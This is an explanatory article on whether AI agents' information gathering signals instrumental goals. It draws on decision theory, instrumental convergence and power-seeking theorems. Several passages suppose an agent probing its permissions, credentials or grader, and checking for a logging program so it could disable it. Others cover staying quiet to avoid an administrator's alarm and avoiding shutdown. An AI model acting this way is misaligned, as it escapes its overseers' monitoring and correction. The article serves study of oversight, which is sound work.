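# Information gathering as an early sign of instrumental behavior in AI agents

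## What information gathering by an AI agent is

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser and reading their output. Information gathering is any action whose main effect is that the agent learns something, whether or not the task calls for it. Examples include opening a file, listing a folder, querying a server for its software version, and sending a request that will probably fail in order to read the error message.

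Information gathering matters to AI safety because most of the harmful things an agent could do require it to find something out first. An agent cannot copy a password it has not found, or switch off a monitoring program it does not know about. Information gathering could therefore be an early sign of instrumental behavior, which is action an agent takes to further another goal and not for its own sake. However, agents with harmless tasks also gather information before they act, and their users expect them to.

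### One task, step by step

A user might ask a coding agent to raise the request timeout of a web application (how long it waits for an answer before giving up) to 30 seconds. The model at the center of the agent receives the user's message, some standing instructions and a list of tools, but usually not the application's files. The model can only produce text, including requests to run tools. An ordinary program around the model runs each requested tool and adds the output to what the model reads next.

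The agent first runs `ls`, which lists the contents of a directory, and sees `config.yaml` among the names. It prints that file with `cat config.yaml` and finds a line setting the timeout to 10. It then runs `test -w config.yaml`, which confirms that the agent's account may write to the file. None of these three commands changes anything. The agent then changes the 10 to a 30, runs the application's tests, and reports back.

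Companies generally build agents to gather information before they act. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, divides a task into three phases (gather context, take action, verify results) and notes that the phases blend together. Anthropic's guide for developers who build their own agents describes the same cycle, in which the model evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives the results, and repeats until the task is complete. In an example from Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an agent asked to add a "like" button reads the code, makes the edit, and runs the tests. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also runs on a loop, which Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. Because agents are designed to work this way, the mere fact that an agent looked before it acted is almost no evidence about its purposes.

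Reviewers judge an agent's past conduct from the transcript, which contains the agent's actions, their results and, if it was saved, the model's written reasoning.

### Why the agent has to look

The user's request about the timeout does not give the agent enough information to know what to do, because the right action depends on how the application is configured. In one application, the number in `config.yaml` sets the timeout. In another, the file contains the same line, but a setting elsewhere on the machine overrides it, so editing the file would have no effect.

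Partial observability means that an agent's observations don't determine what state the world is in. A chess program doesn't face this problem because the whole position is on the board, but a coding agent almost always does. It can have at most a belief state, which assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world. For example, it might assign a 90% probability to having found the right file and 10% to something overriding that file. Gathering information changes these probabilities, and is worthwhile when the result could change what the agent does next. The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard mathematical model of acting under partial observability, makes this idea exact.

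Partial observability covers much more than the files. At the start, the agent in the example also does not know what its account is allowed to do, what else is running on the machine, or how anyone will check its work. Any of these facts could be relevant to its task or to a plan that nobody assigned.

### Instrumental and convergent goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. An instrumental goal is convergent if it helps with a wide range of final goals. Similarly, the passengers on an airplane have all bought tickets, though they are flying for unrelated reasons and none of them needed a special urge to buy tickets. This comparison comes from *Instrumental convergence*, a reference entry on GreaterWrong, which mirrors the rationalist forum LessWrong.

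The application to AI goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The abstract lists drives to model their own operation, improve themselves, make their goals explicit, protect those goals from modification, protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. It does not list acquiring information as a separate drive.

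The drive closest to information gathering is the drive to model one's own operation. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk on the paper, explains that a change to a system's own software affects everything the system does from then on. A botched change could leave the system working against its present goals, so it would study itself in detail before altering anything. This argument supports gathering information before acting, but only information about the system itself. In the same talk, Omohundro named space, time, free energy and matter as resources, but not information.

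In a later and shorter statement, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) placed information about the outside world under resource acquisition, next to an "exploration drive" to search for more resources. It said that systems would seek information "through trading, spying, breaking in, or through better sensors". Spying and breaking in are harmful in themselves, so in those cases gathering information is all or part of the harm, rather than a step toward it.

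The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chances of success across many final goals and many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He covers information in a single sentence under cognitive enhancement, writing that "agents will tend to instrumentally value many kinds of information". He supports this in a footnote with decision theory, which defines the value of information as the difference between how well an agent expects to do if it decides with the information and if it decides without it.

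Bostrom qualified this claim more than later summaries of the thesis tend to suggest. Gathering information takes time and effort, and information that will never affect a decision is worthless to an agent that does not value knowledge for its own sake. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need to know things itself, and an agent whose thinking others can inspect may do better by staying ignorant. Bostrom also warned that the thesis predicts which instrumental values an agent will pursue, not how it will pursue them. For coding agents, the thesis therefore gives some reason to expect them to gather information, but almost no reason to expect any particular command.

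Bostrom describes an agent with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could still use spare resources to verify repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each further test adds less than the last, but the agent keeps testing as long as no other action is expected to add more. Bostrom uses the example to make a point about resources, but the agent spends those resources on gathering information, so the example also shows that a small, harmless goal can lead to a great deal of checking.

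The first attempts to formalize the thesis do not explain why an agent would gather information. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) divided a model universe into regions and proved that an agent will take resources from a region it cares nothing about whenever those resources let it do better elsewhere. Their agent selects the best possible strategy, which they acknowledge amounts to assuming it is more or less omniscient, and an omniscient agent has no need to gather information. They left agents with limited abilities to future work, and suggested that such agents might have convergent reasons to acquire computing power and facts that are hard to compute.

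In a 2023 draft, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to challenge the thesis. He concluded that if an agent's desires were random, one should not give better than even odds that its choices would promote its survival, cognitive enhancement or resources. Bostrom classed information under cognitive enhancement, so the result applies to information gathering too, but perhaps only weakly. Reading a file before editing it is a much smaller step than becoming more intelligent, and it is useful because the agent makes a specific choice right afterwards.

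The founding texts say only in passing that information gathering is convergent, and they leave open how broad a behavior the claim covers. GreaterWrong offers a rough test: a strategy counts as convergent if, for at least 90% of possible goals, the best plan anyone can find uses it. Being better than doing nothing is not enough. Paying $20,000 for a flight to San Francisco may be better than not going, but it is not the best plan if someone else is selling the seat for $400. Very general strategies pass the test easily because it is hard to think of a better plan that avoids them. "Acquire resources" is a plausible convergent strategy, but "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes" mostly is not. By the same reasoning, "find out what you need to know" passes, but "list every permission this account holds" needs a separate argument.

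### What the agent is looking at

Since the general category covers nearly everything a competent agent does, it helps to sort information gathering by its object.

| Object | Example | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own material | `cat config.yaml` | The current value of the setting it has to change |
| The wider system | `ps aux` | Which programs are running on the machine, and under whose account |
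| Its own permissions | `sudo -l` | Which commands it may run with administrator rights |
| Other accounts and secrets | `cat ~/.aws/credentials` | Access keys for a cloud service, if the file exists |
| Whoever grades or oversees it | `cat tests/grade.py` | How a script will score its work |

The table's rows run roughly from least to most suspicious. Few people would worry about the first, and most would want an explanation for the fourth. But what an agent inspects isn't enough to show whether the inspection is suspicious, because the task may require it. An agent that has to install a package needs to know whether it has administrator rights, so running `sudo -l` is ordinary diligence. An agent repairing a broken cloud deployment may have to open the credentials file, because an expired key may be the fault. The last row is the hardest to judge. Running a project's tests belongs to the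 verification phase of the normal loop, and a programmer who wants to know why a test fails opens the test. If the test is also the grader, the same file is both task material and part of the agent's oversight.

Reconnaissance is information gathering about the environment, its limits or its overseers that goes beyond what the assigned task needs. Permission enumeration, which is listing or testing what an account, key or tool is allowed to do, may or may not be reconnaissance, depending on the task. There is no sharp line between what a task needs and what it doesn't. Someone has to judge what the timeout job required, often without having done the job.

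### Three claims, and three reasons to look

The statement that information gathering is an early sign of instrumental behavior combines three separate claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

The convergence claim is that gathering information is useful for almost any final goal. Arguments like Bostrom's support it, and researchers can test it by varying an agent's goal while keeping its surroundings the same.

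The order claim is that gathering information is the first step toward a harmful act that an outsider can see. Testing it means reading transcripts of harmful runs from the beginning. The claim is trivial for an agent built to gather context first, since that agent will do so in nearly every run, harmful or not. The claim can also fail, because an agent may already know what it needs from its training or instructions and have no reason to look. It covers only visible steps, because a plan may form in reasoning that nobody recorded.

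If a kind of information gathering is a warning sign, runs that include it turn harmful more often than runs that don't. A collection of incidents can't establish this on its own, because the comparison also requires harmless runs.

The convergence claim is in tension with the warning claim. If gathering information helps with nearly every goal, then agents with harmless goals do it about as often as agents with harmful ones, and observing it should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether an agent's goals are harmful. A useful warning sign has to be something harmless agents mostly don't do. Narrower forms of information gathering, such as searching for other people's keys when the task concerns a timeout, are better candidates, but the general argument from convergence is weakest for them.

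Even when an agent gathers information only in a narrow sense, its reason for doing so can be unclear. Suppose `sudo -l` appears early in a transcript. The agent may have run it out of habit, because checking permissions at the start prevented failed attempts in many practice tasks and training reinforced the check. GreaterWrong notes that reinforcing whatever accompanied success can produce much the same behavior as deliberate calculation. It describes human curiosity as a drive that evolution installed, whereas a pure calculator would work out the value of each fact. The task may instead have called for the command because the next step was an installation, or the agent may have had some further goal, such as finding out whether it could stop the program that logs its actions.

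In all three cases, the transcript contains the same seven-character command and the same output. The agent's written reasoning, its later steps and variations on the task can sometimes distinguish the cases. Whatever prompted the command, the output stays in the model's context from then on. An agent that lists its permissions from habit therefore has information in its context showing that it can stop the logging program. If it later meets an obstacle that stopping the program would remove, the habitual check will have been a precursor, an earlier step that made the harmful one possible, even though it didn't indicate any further aim at the time.

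## What decision theory says about when looking pays

A check such as `sudo -l` takes an agent a moment and gives it information. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, provides a way to calculate how much that information is worth to an agent with a given goal. Two of its theorems also hold for every goal, and they are the strongest support for the claim that information gathering is convergent. Both theorems assume idealized conditions that real agents often don't meet.

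### Acting without seeing the state

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought the POMDP from operations research into AI planning. A POMDP has six parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- A, the actions open to the agent
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s
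- Ω, the observations the agent can receive
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′

The agent never sees s itself. It has a belief state b, which assigns a probability b(s) to each state, and it revises b by Bayes' rule after every action and observation:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum is the probability of ending up in s′ before the observation comes in. Multiplying by O raises the probability of states in which that observation was likely, and dividing makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A correctly computed belief state contains everything in the agent's history that bears on the present state, so the agent can choose its next action from b alone. The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

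The definition does not separate actions that gather information from actions that change the world. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that nearly every action does both. A robot that stops to ask for directions also delays its arrival, and one that drives into a wall also learns that the corridor is a dead end.

Their best-known example is the tiger problem. An agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the reward door scores +10, and opening the tiger's door scores −100. The agent can also listen, which scores −1 and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door and the game starts again.

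An agent that opens a door without listening has an expected reward of (10 − 100) ÷ 2 = −45. If it first hears the tiger on the left, its belief that the tiger is there rises from 50% to 85%, and the expected reward for opening the right-hand door is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If it hears the tiger on the left a second time, the belief rises to 0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 97%.

| What the agent has heard | Probability that the other door is safe | Expected value of opening it |
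|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | −45 |
| The tiger once | 85% | −6.5 |
| The tiger twice, on the same side | 97.0% | +6.7 |
| The tiger three times, on the same side | 99.5% | +9.4 |

These values exclude the penalty for listening. One listen greatly improves the agent's odds, but acting on it still loses on average because the penalty for finding the tiger is ten times the reward. If two listens disagree, the agent's odds return to 50%.

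The best policy for the endlessly repeating game is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other. If listening is accurate only 65% of the time, the required lead rises to five. The best lead also depends on what else the agent could do with its time. If the game ends for good when a door opens, a short calculation shows that waiting for a lead of three earns about 5.2 on average after subtracting the penalty for listening, against 4.0 for a lead of two. In the repeating game, the extra listening isn't worth it because it delays the next reward.

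### The value of a single observation

Ronald Howard defined the value of information in 1966. For an observation o, the formula is:

VOI = Σₒ Pr(o) × maxₐ E[U(a) | o] − maxₐ E[U(a)]

If an agent must open a door either now or after one listen, listening first raises its expected reward from −45 to −6.5, a gain of 38.5 before subtracting the penalty of 1 for listening.

The answer changes if the agent may also walk away with nothing. Opening a door after one listen would still lose 6.5 on average, so the agent walks away whatever it hears, and a single listen is worth zero. Two listens agree 74.5% of the time, and opening a door is then worth 6.7 on average, so the pair is worth about 5, or about 3 after subtracting 1 for each listen. An observation can therefore be worthless alone but worth making as part of a series. Someone who judges each command in a transcript separately, by what it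 could have changed, may mistake a sensible search for aimless exploration.

### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers expected utility. Frank Ramsey had earlier sketched a version in an unpublished note, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) finds another in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

The proof is short. An agent can choose an act a now, or make a free observation o and then choose. It assigns probability Pr(s) to each state s, and U(a, s) is the utility of act a in that state. Choosing now is worth

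maxₐ Σₛ Pr(s) U(a, s)

In every state, the probabilities of the possible observations add up to 1, so splitting the sum by observation leaves its value unchanged:

(1) maxₐ Σₒ Σₛ Pr(s) Pr(o | s) U(a, s)

Looking first is worth

Σₒ Pr(o) maxₐ Σₛ Pr(s | o) U(a, s)

By Bayes' theorem, Pr(o) Pr(s | o) equals Pr(s) Pr(o | s), so this is the same as

(2) Σₒ maxₐ Σₛ Pr(s) Pr(o | s) U(a, s)

The two expressions differ only in the order of the maximum and the first sum. In (1) the agent picks one act for all observations, while in (2) it picks the best act for each. The agent in (2) could always pick the act it would have picked in (1), so (2) is at least as large. It is strictly larger unless one act is best after every observation that might occur.

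In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximize national income and can set a separate tax regime for each US state. Giving each state the regime that works best there can't produce less income than a uniform regime would, because the government could still choose the same regime everywhere.

Good's result is about expected outcomes. A particular observation may mislead an agent into a worse act than it would have chosen without looking, but before looking, the agent cannot expect to end up worse off.

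The proof holds regardless of what U rewards. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes from this that acquiring information is a convergent instrumental goal. This includes both gathering new evidence and making cognitive improvements that let an agent extract more from evidence it already has. The paper's wider argument is about power, which is a separate question from whether an agent should read a file.

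### From one goal to all goals

Good's theorem compares looking with not looking, while the statistician David Blackwell compared different ways of looking, which he called experiments. An experiment is any procedure whose result depends on the state of the world, perhaps with some randomness. Listening at a door and running `sudo -l` are both experiments. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) counts one experiment as more informative than another if, whatever actions are available, an agent using the first can match any pattern of expected losses that it could achieve with the second.

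The theorem identifies the pairs for which this holds. As stated in *Algebraic Properties of Blackwell's Order and A Cardinal Measure of Informativeness* (Kosenko, 2021), every expected-utility maximizer finds experiment A at least as good as experiment B exactly when B is a "garbling" of A. This means that someone with A's result could produce B's by blurring it or throwing part of it away, without looking at the world again.

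If B is a garbling of A, an agent that has A's result can garble it and so do anything it could have done with B's. It is harder to prove the converse, that if B is not a garbling of A, B is the better experiment for some goal. Blackwell proved this for worlds with two states in 1951 and for the general case in 1953.

`sudo -l` lists the commands a user may run, and adding a command's name limits the answer to that command. Anyone with the full list could work out the short answer, so an expected-utility maximizer has no reason to prefer the short one if both queries take the same effort and carry the same risk. In decision theory, the short answer is a garbling of the full list. Seeing nothing is a garbling of every experiment, so whatever the agent's goal, looking is at least as good as not looking when it takes no effort and carries no risk.

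This is a convergence result in a strict sense. *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* shows that the equivalence still holds when only the utility varies and the available actions and initial beliefs are fixed. Two agents with the same available actions and beliefs but opposite aims would therefore agree about every pair of experiments that the theorem ranks.

Kosenko notes that, loosely speaking, most pairs of experiments have no Blackwell ranking. For example, nobody can work out the output of `ps aux` from the contents of `config.yaml`, or the reverse. An agent that has to change a timeout will usually want the file, but one that wants to know what is monitoring it will want the list of running programs. Convergence thus applies to looking in general but is little help in predicting where an agent will look.

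### How many goals gain something

Good's theorem rules out a loss from an observation, but the gain can be zero. The following calculation illustrates how often the gain is positive, though it is not an estimate for real agents.

Suppose an agent has n actions and the world has k possible states. Each combination of action and state has a payoff drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and each complete set of payoffs represents one possible goal. A free probe reveals the state exactly.

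The probe is useless only if the same action is best in every state. Each of the n actions has probability 1/nᵏ of being best in all k states, so the probability of a useless probe is n × 1/nᵏ = n^−(k−1). For the remaining 1 − n^−(k−1) of goals, the best action depends on the state, and the agent strictly gains by looking. With two actions and two states, that is half of all goals. With ten actions and two states it is 90%, which is also GreaterWrong's threshold for calling a strategy convergent, and a third state raises it to 99%.

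Even a small penalty for probing makes it worthwhile for far fewer goals. With two actions, two equally likely states, and payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gain from the probe is only 0.05, and the share of goals that gain more than an amount c is ½(1 − 2c)⁴. If probing lowers the payoff by 0.1, a tenth of the payoff range, it is worthwhile for about 20% of goals, compared with 50% with no penalty.

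Modeling goals as random, with independent payoffs in each state, also assumes that every difference between states matters to every goal. In practice, most differences don't matter to a real goal. A user who wants a longer timeout is equally happy whether or not a logging program is running, so the analyst should not count those as two states. The number k depends on how the analyst divides up the world, and splitting one state into two that differ only in irrelevant ways raises the calculated share without giving any real agent a new reason to look. The formula is therefore most misleading for facts remote from an agent's task, such as who is watching it.

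### Which facts matter to which agent

A better approach is to write down what an agent's success depends on. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) does this with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose nodes are decisions, utilities, and everything else. Arrows show what influences what, and an arrow from a fact to a decision means the agent sees that fact before it decides. A fact X has value of information if adding an arrow from X to the decision would raise the best expected utility the agent can achieve.

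The test for this uses only the graph:

1. Draw an arrow from X to the decision. X must not be a consequence of the decision.
2. Treat the decision, and everything else the agent observes before making it, as known.
3. Look for an open path from X to any utility that the decision can affect.

A path is open if information can travel along it. A known node blocks a path when it is a link in a causal chain or a common cause of its neighbors on the path. A common effect of its neighbors, however, blocks the path unless the agent knows that effect or one of its consequences. For example, a flat battery or an empty tank can keep a car from starting. The state of the battery is normally no evidence about the tank, but once a driver knows that the car won't start, finding the battery in order makes an empty tank more likely.

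Observing X cannot help if no path is open, but if one is open, observing X helps in at least one model that fits the graph. Everitt and colleagues gave the first correct proof of the second claim, which implies that improving the test requires information beyond the graph.

In the main example, a university predicts applicants' grades. The school an applicant attended affects the quality of their education and therefore their grade. Gender is assumed not to affect the grade, so only the school has value of information to the predictor.

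We can draw the timeout job the same way. The decision is which setting to edit, and the utility depends on whether the application then waits 30 seconds. A possible override elsewhere on the machine affects that outcome, so it passes the test. The logging program does not, because no path connects it to the timeout. If the agent also gains when nobody learns how it did the job, an arrow runs from the logging program to the utility. Finding out whether the program is running can then be valuable, provided the agent has an action whose success depends on whether the program is running.

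This gives an exact meaning to the idea of looking at more than a task needs. An agent that spends effort to observe a fact with no open path to its assigned goal is either making a mistake or serving some other goal. But the graph is hard to draw correctly. If the logging program sometimes locks `config.yaml`, an honest agent also has a reason to check for the logging program, and a reviewer who doesn't know about the lock will draw the wrong conclusion. The test also doesn't measure how much a fact is worth, and it covers only one decision, while an agent's run contains many. Analysts can reduce a longer run to a single decision only by fixing in advance how the agent will make its later ones.

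### When looking does not pay

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's general conclusion "clearly false". The algebra in Good's proof is sound, so the dispute is about its assumptions.

The most obvious assumption is that looking is free. Ahmed and Salow take "free" to exclude every cost, including time and lost opportunities, and almost no real observation meets that standard. Information that cannot change the agent's choice is not worth any cost. When the cost is zero, a rational agent may look at irrelevant things or ignore them, and neither behavior is evidence of anything.

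*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) argues that an agent should decide whether to explore by weighing both its uncertainty and the cost. Current agents often do this poorly. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) judges tool calls by whether the model needs help, how much the call improves its performance, and whether the improvement justifies the price. Four of the seven models it evaluated made redundant calls and did worse. Web searches for the whole task cost $0.94 in one setup with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and $5.80 in another.

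In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), a simple classifier uses the model's internal activations to estimate whether a task needs a tool before the model writes anything. The method then begins the model's reply with a sentence that steers it toward or away from a tool call. This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%, so more than a third of the calls had added very little. An agent that opens a file it doesn't need may simply have misjudged how useful the file would be.

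A reviewer can't calculate the exact value of a tool call from one transcript, because that would require knowing what the agent would have done without the call. *ToolGate* (2026) makes this point about agents that handle images and text, whose tool calls it treats as value-of-information problems.

Redundant calls go along with worse performance, which is odd given Good's theorem. Information can take more effort to get than it is worth, but that effort can't make the agent's answers worse. The theorem assumes the agent is certain that it will update correctly on what it learns and then choose the best act, as the philosopher Brian Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge*. A failure of this assumption could explain the worse performance. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to insert a worm into the prisoner's brain, which will make the prisoner believe the opposite of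 whatever an experiment shows. That prisoner should refuse the experiment. A model that gives too much weight to an irrelevant search result also updates incorrectly, though less drastically.

#### Looking can change what is there

Good's proof also assumes that the observation does not change the relevant facts. Skyrms's counterexample comes from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up.

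Other people can also react to being observed. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* extends the theory to cases in which one party's experiment changes how its competitors behave. Suppose an agent tries an access key it has found to see what it opens, and the attempt alerts an administrator. An agent with nothing to hide may have to answer a question, but if the agent has a plan that the administrator would stop, the alert could end that plan.

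A POMDP can model such cases because T, the probabilities of what each action leads to, includes the administrator's response. When an alarm is visible, looking loses the most value for agents with the most to hide, so if they understand the alarm, they may look less than honest agents do.

#### Agents that follow other rules

Under some decision rules other than expected-utility maximization, an agent can prefer not to look even when looking is free and changes nothing. Ahmed and Salow give an example based on a lottery that draws a number from 1 to 100. One option pays $1 million whatever the number. The other pays nothing on 1, $5 million on 2 to 11, and $1 million on 12 to 100. Many people take the certain million.

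Suppose they can find out, before choosing, whether the number is above 11. If it is, both options pay the same. If it isn't, the choice is between a certain $1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, and some people would then switch to the gamble. Anyone who plans to switch has in effect chosen the option they rejected at the start, so by their earlier preferences they should decline to look.

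People who wouldn't switch have the same problem with a second pair of options, identical to the first except that numbers above 11 pay nothing. Most people then prefer the chance of $5 million to the slightly larger chance of $1 million. But after learning that the number is 11 or less, someone who prefers a certain million to the gamble would switch to the million. Expected-utility maximizers never have this combination of preferences, but people who care about avoiding risk often do, and philosophers disagree about whether it is irrational. *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), by the philosopher Lara Buchak, identifies the general pattern that looking is a bad idea when the gains from accurate evidence do not make up for the risk of misleading evidence.

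*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem also does not hold for agents with imprecise beliefs, such as a probability somewhere between 30% and 60%, under plausible decision rules for such beliefs.

Skyrms adds a version of Newcomb's problem from evidential decision theory, in which an agent rates an act by how good it would be to learn that it had chosen that act. An opaque box contains $1 million if a fairly reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected it to also take a transparent box containing $1,000. An evidential decision theorist takes only the opaque box, but would refuse a free look inside it before choosing. After looking, the theorist would do better to take both boxes whatever the opaque box held, and being someone who takes both is evidence that the opaque box is empty.

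Inexact perception is the last of these exceptions. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings. A glance narrows the hand's position to three neighboring values without revealing which is the middle one. If the true position is odd, two of the three candidates are even, and vice versa, so a glance always makes the wrong answer look twice as likely as the right one. Someone who plans to bet on odd or even therefore does better not to glance. The example depends on a disputed view of what people learn by looking, and it has little bearing on a coding agent, because commands return exact text.

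A weaker principle holds in all the counterexamples that Ahmed and Salow consider. A rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so for free. It keeps every option it had before, since it can still plan to do the same thing whatever the answer. Looking first is one way to make an act depend on a fact, but a coding agent could instead write a single command that edits `config.yaml` if the account has permission and does nothing otherwise. It then gets the benefit of a check without reading the result. A reviewer searching the transcript for a separate check before the edit would find none, even though the action depended on the permission.

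### When is checking a permission worth its cost?

In a simple model of permissions, let p be the agent's probability that its account has the permission an action requires. If the account has it, the action brings a gain G. If not, trying the action causes a loss L. The agent can also skip the action and get zero.

Without a check, the best the agent can do is the larger of pG − (1 − p)L and zero. With a reliable check, it acts only when it has permission and expects pG. The value of the check is the difference, which works out as the smaller of two amounts:

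value of the check = min[(1 − p)L, pG]

By checking first, an agent that would otherwise have gone ahead avoids an expected loss of (1 − p)L, and one that would have held back gains an expected pG. The agent should check if this benefit is greater than what it gives up by checking.

Suppose G is 10 and the agent is 95% sure that it has permission. If the task is to edit a text file, a failed attempt usually just returns an error message, so L might be 0.1. Checking first is then worth 0.005, which hardly justifies a separate command, and the agent can try the edit and see whether it works. Now suppose the task is to restructure a database, and a missing permission would stop the job halfway and leave the data inconsistent, so that L is 100. The same check is worth 5. If the agent has just set up the account and is 99.9% sure of its permissions, the value falls to 0.1.

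A careful agent should therefore check more before actions where a mistake would be serious, which are also the situations where a harmful agent could do the most damage. An agent that checks whether it has permission before deleting a directory is acting rationally under this decision model, whether or not anyone asked it to delete the directory.

The model also explains much permission enumeration without assuming a hidden goal. When one command returns the whole list, seeing every permission takes an agent no more effort than seeing the one it needs now, and some of the others may matter later. The explanation is weaker when each answer takes more effort to get. On a cloud account where the agent has to test permissions one request at a time, an agent that needs two permissions and tests 300 has made 298 requests that could not improve its work on the task. The cause could be habit, a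 poor sense of what the task required, or a goal that the task did not include.

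## Whether looking leads to power-seeking, and whether it comes first

Listing the commands an account may run harms nobody, but an agent could use the list to do harm. Most of the theory behind this worry concerns power. If power is a convergent goal, and agents must gather information before they can gain any, then gathering information would be the start of power-seeking, which is worth stopping. However, the best-known theorem about power describes agents that never need to gather information.

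### A theorem about agents with nothing to learn

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. They work with Markov decision processes (MDPs), which are like POMDPs except that the agent sees the state directly.

The proof is based on a counting argument. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a simple version using the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose his goal assigns these three outcomes the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Of the six possible orders, two make death the best outcome and four make one of the fruits the best. So twice as many of these goals favor staying alive as favor dying, and the same would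 be true for any three different numbers.

The general theorem compares two actions by what the agent could go on to do after each. Suppose the possibilities after the first action contain a relabeled copy of those after the second, and the agent can reach each set of possibilities only through the corresponding action. Then, for any reward function, at least as many ways of reassigning its rewards among the states favor the first action as favor the second. In the theorem, "most" refers only to this count of reassignments, which doesn't predict which rewards developers will choose. A companion result covers shutdown, modeled as a state that leads only to itself. Agents that maximize long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown because they could end up in many other states instead.

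Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before. R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E averages over reward functions. If each state's reward is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to a second state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

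More power is not always better, even in this setting. In one of the paper's examples, going north gives the agent a choice of three final states and going northeast gives it only two, so north has more power (3/4 versus 2/3). But the agent can reach two of the three northern states faster by going northeast. North is the best choice only if the remaining state has the highest reward, which happens a third of the time.

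The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent always sees which one it is in, and that the agent follows the best possible policy for its reward function. The value of information is therefore zero in every state. Chance events may still lie ahead, but no observation would reveal them early. In the POMDP version of the timeout job, the agent doesn't know whether it has administrator rights and can run `sudo -l` to find out. In an MDP, the agent already sees those rights as part of the state, so running the command is no better than waiting. So the theorem is no evidence either way about whether power-seeking begins with looking.

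Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are partially observable and that trained agents are rarely optimal, but they expect their main conclusions to generalize. Turner and Tadepalli removed the assumption of optimality, requiring only that a decision procedure be "retargetable", meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. Even a procedure that picks outcomes at random meets this condition. Turner also came to doubt that reward describes what a trained agent wants, and argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning does not in general produce agents that aim at reward.

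### Why belief states do not rescue the result

Treating the agent's belief state as the state turns any POMDP into an MDP, which is fully observable because the agent knows its own beliefs. Looking leads to new belief states, but for several reasons we can't apply the theorem to this MDP to conclude that most goals favor looking.

One obstacle is that there are infinitely many belief states, even with only two states of the world, because an agent's probability for the first can be any number from 0 to 1. Turner and Tadepalli do not assume a finite environment, but they write that they do not see how to apply their result to infinite-state POMDPs. This obstacle is sometimes avoidable, since an agent with a fixed starting belief and a limited number of steps can reach only finitely many beliefs.

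The rewards are a deeper problem because the theorem depends on being free to swap rewards between any two states, but the reward for a belief is an average weighted by probability. An agent that is 70% sure of state 1 and 30% sure of state 2 expects 0.7 × R(1) + 0.3 × R(2). No rewards for the two real states could give an agent 0 when it is certain of either and 1 when it is undecided. Swapping rewards freely among beliefs produces goals like that one, which are about the agent's own uncertainty rather than the world. Swapping rewards only between real states avoids this, but then the observations have to be symmetrical too, and a sensor that detects one state more reliably than the other can break the symmetry.

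Chance adds another difficulty. An agent that listens in the tiger problem can't choose whether it will come to believe that the tiger is probably on the left or probably on the right. Turner and colleagues note that irregular randomness can make their similarity condition hard to meet.

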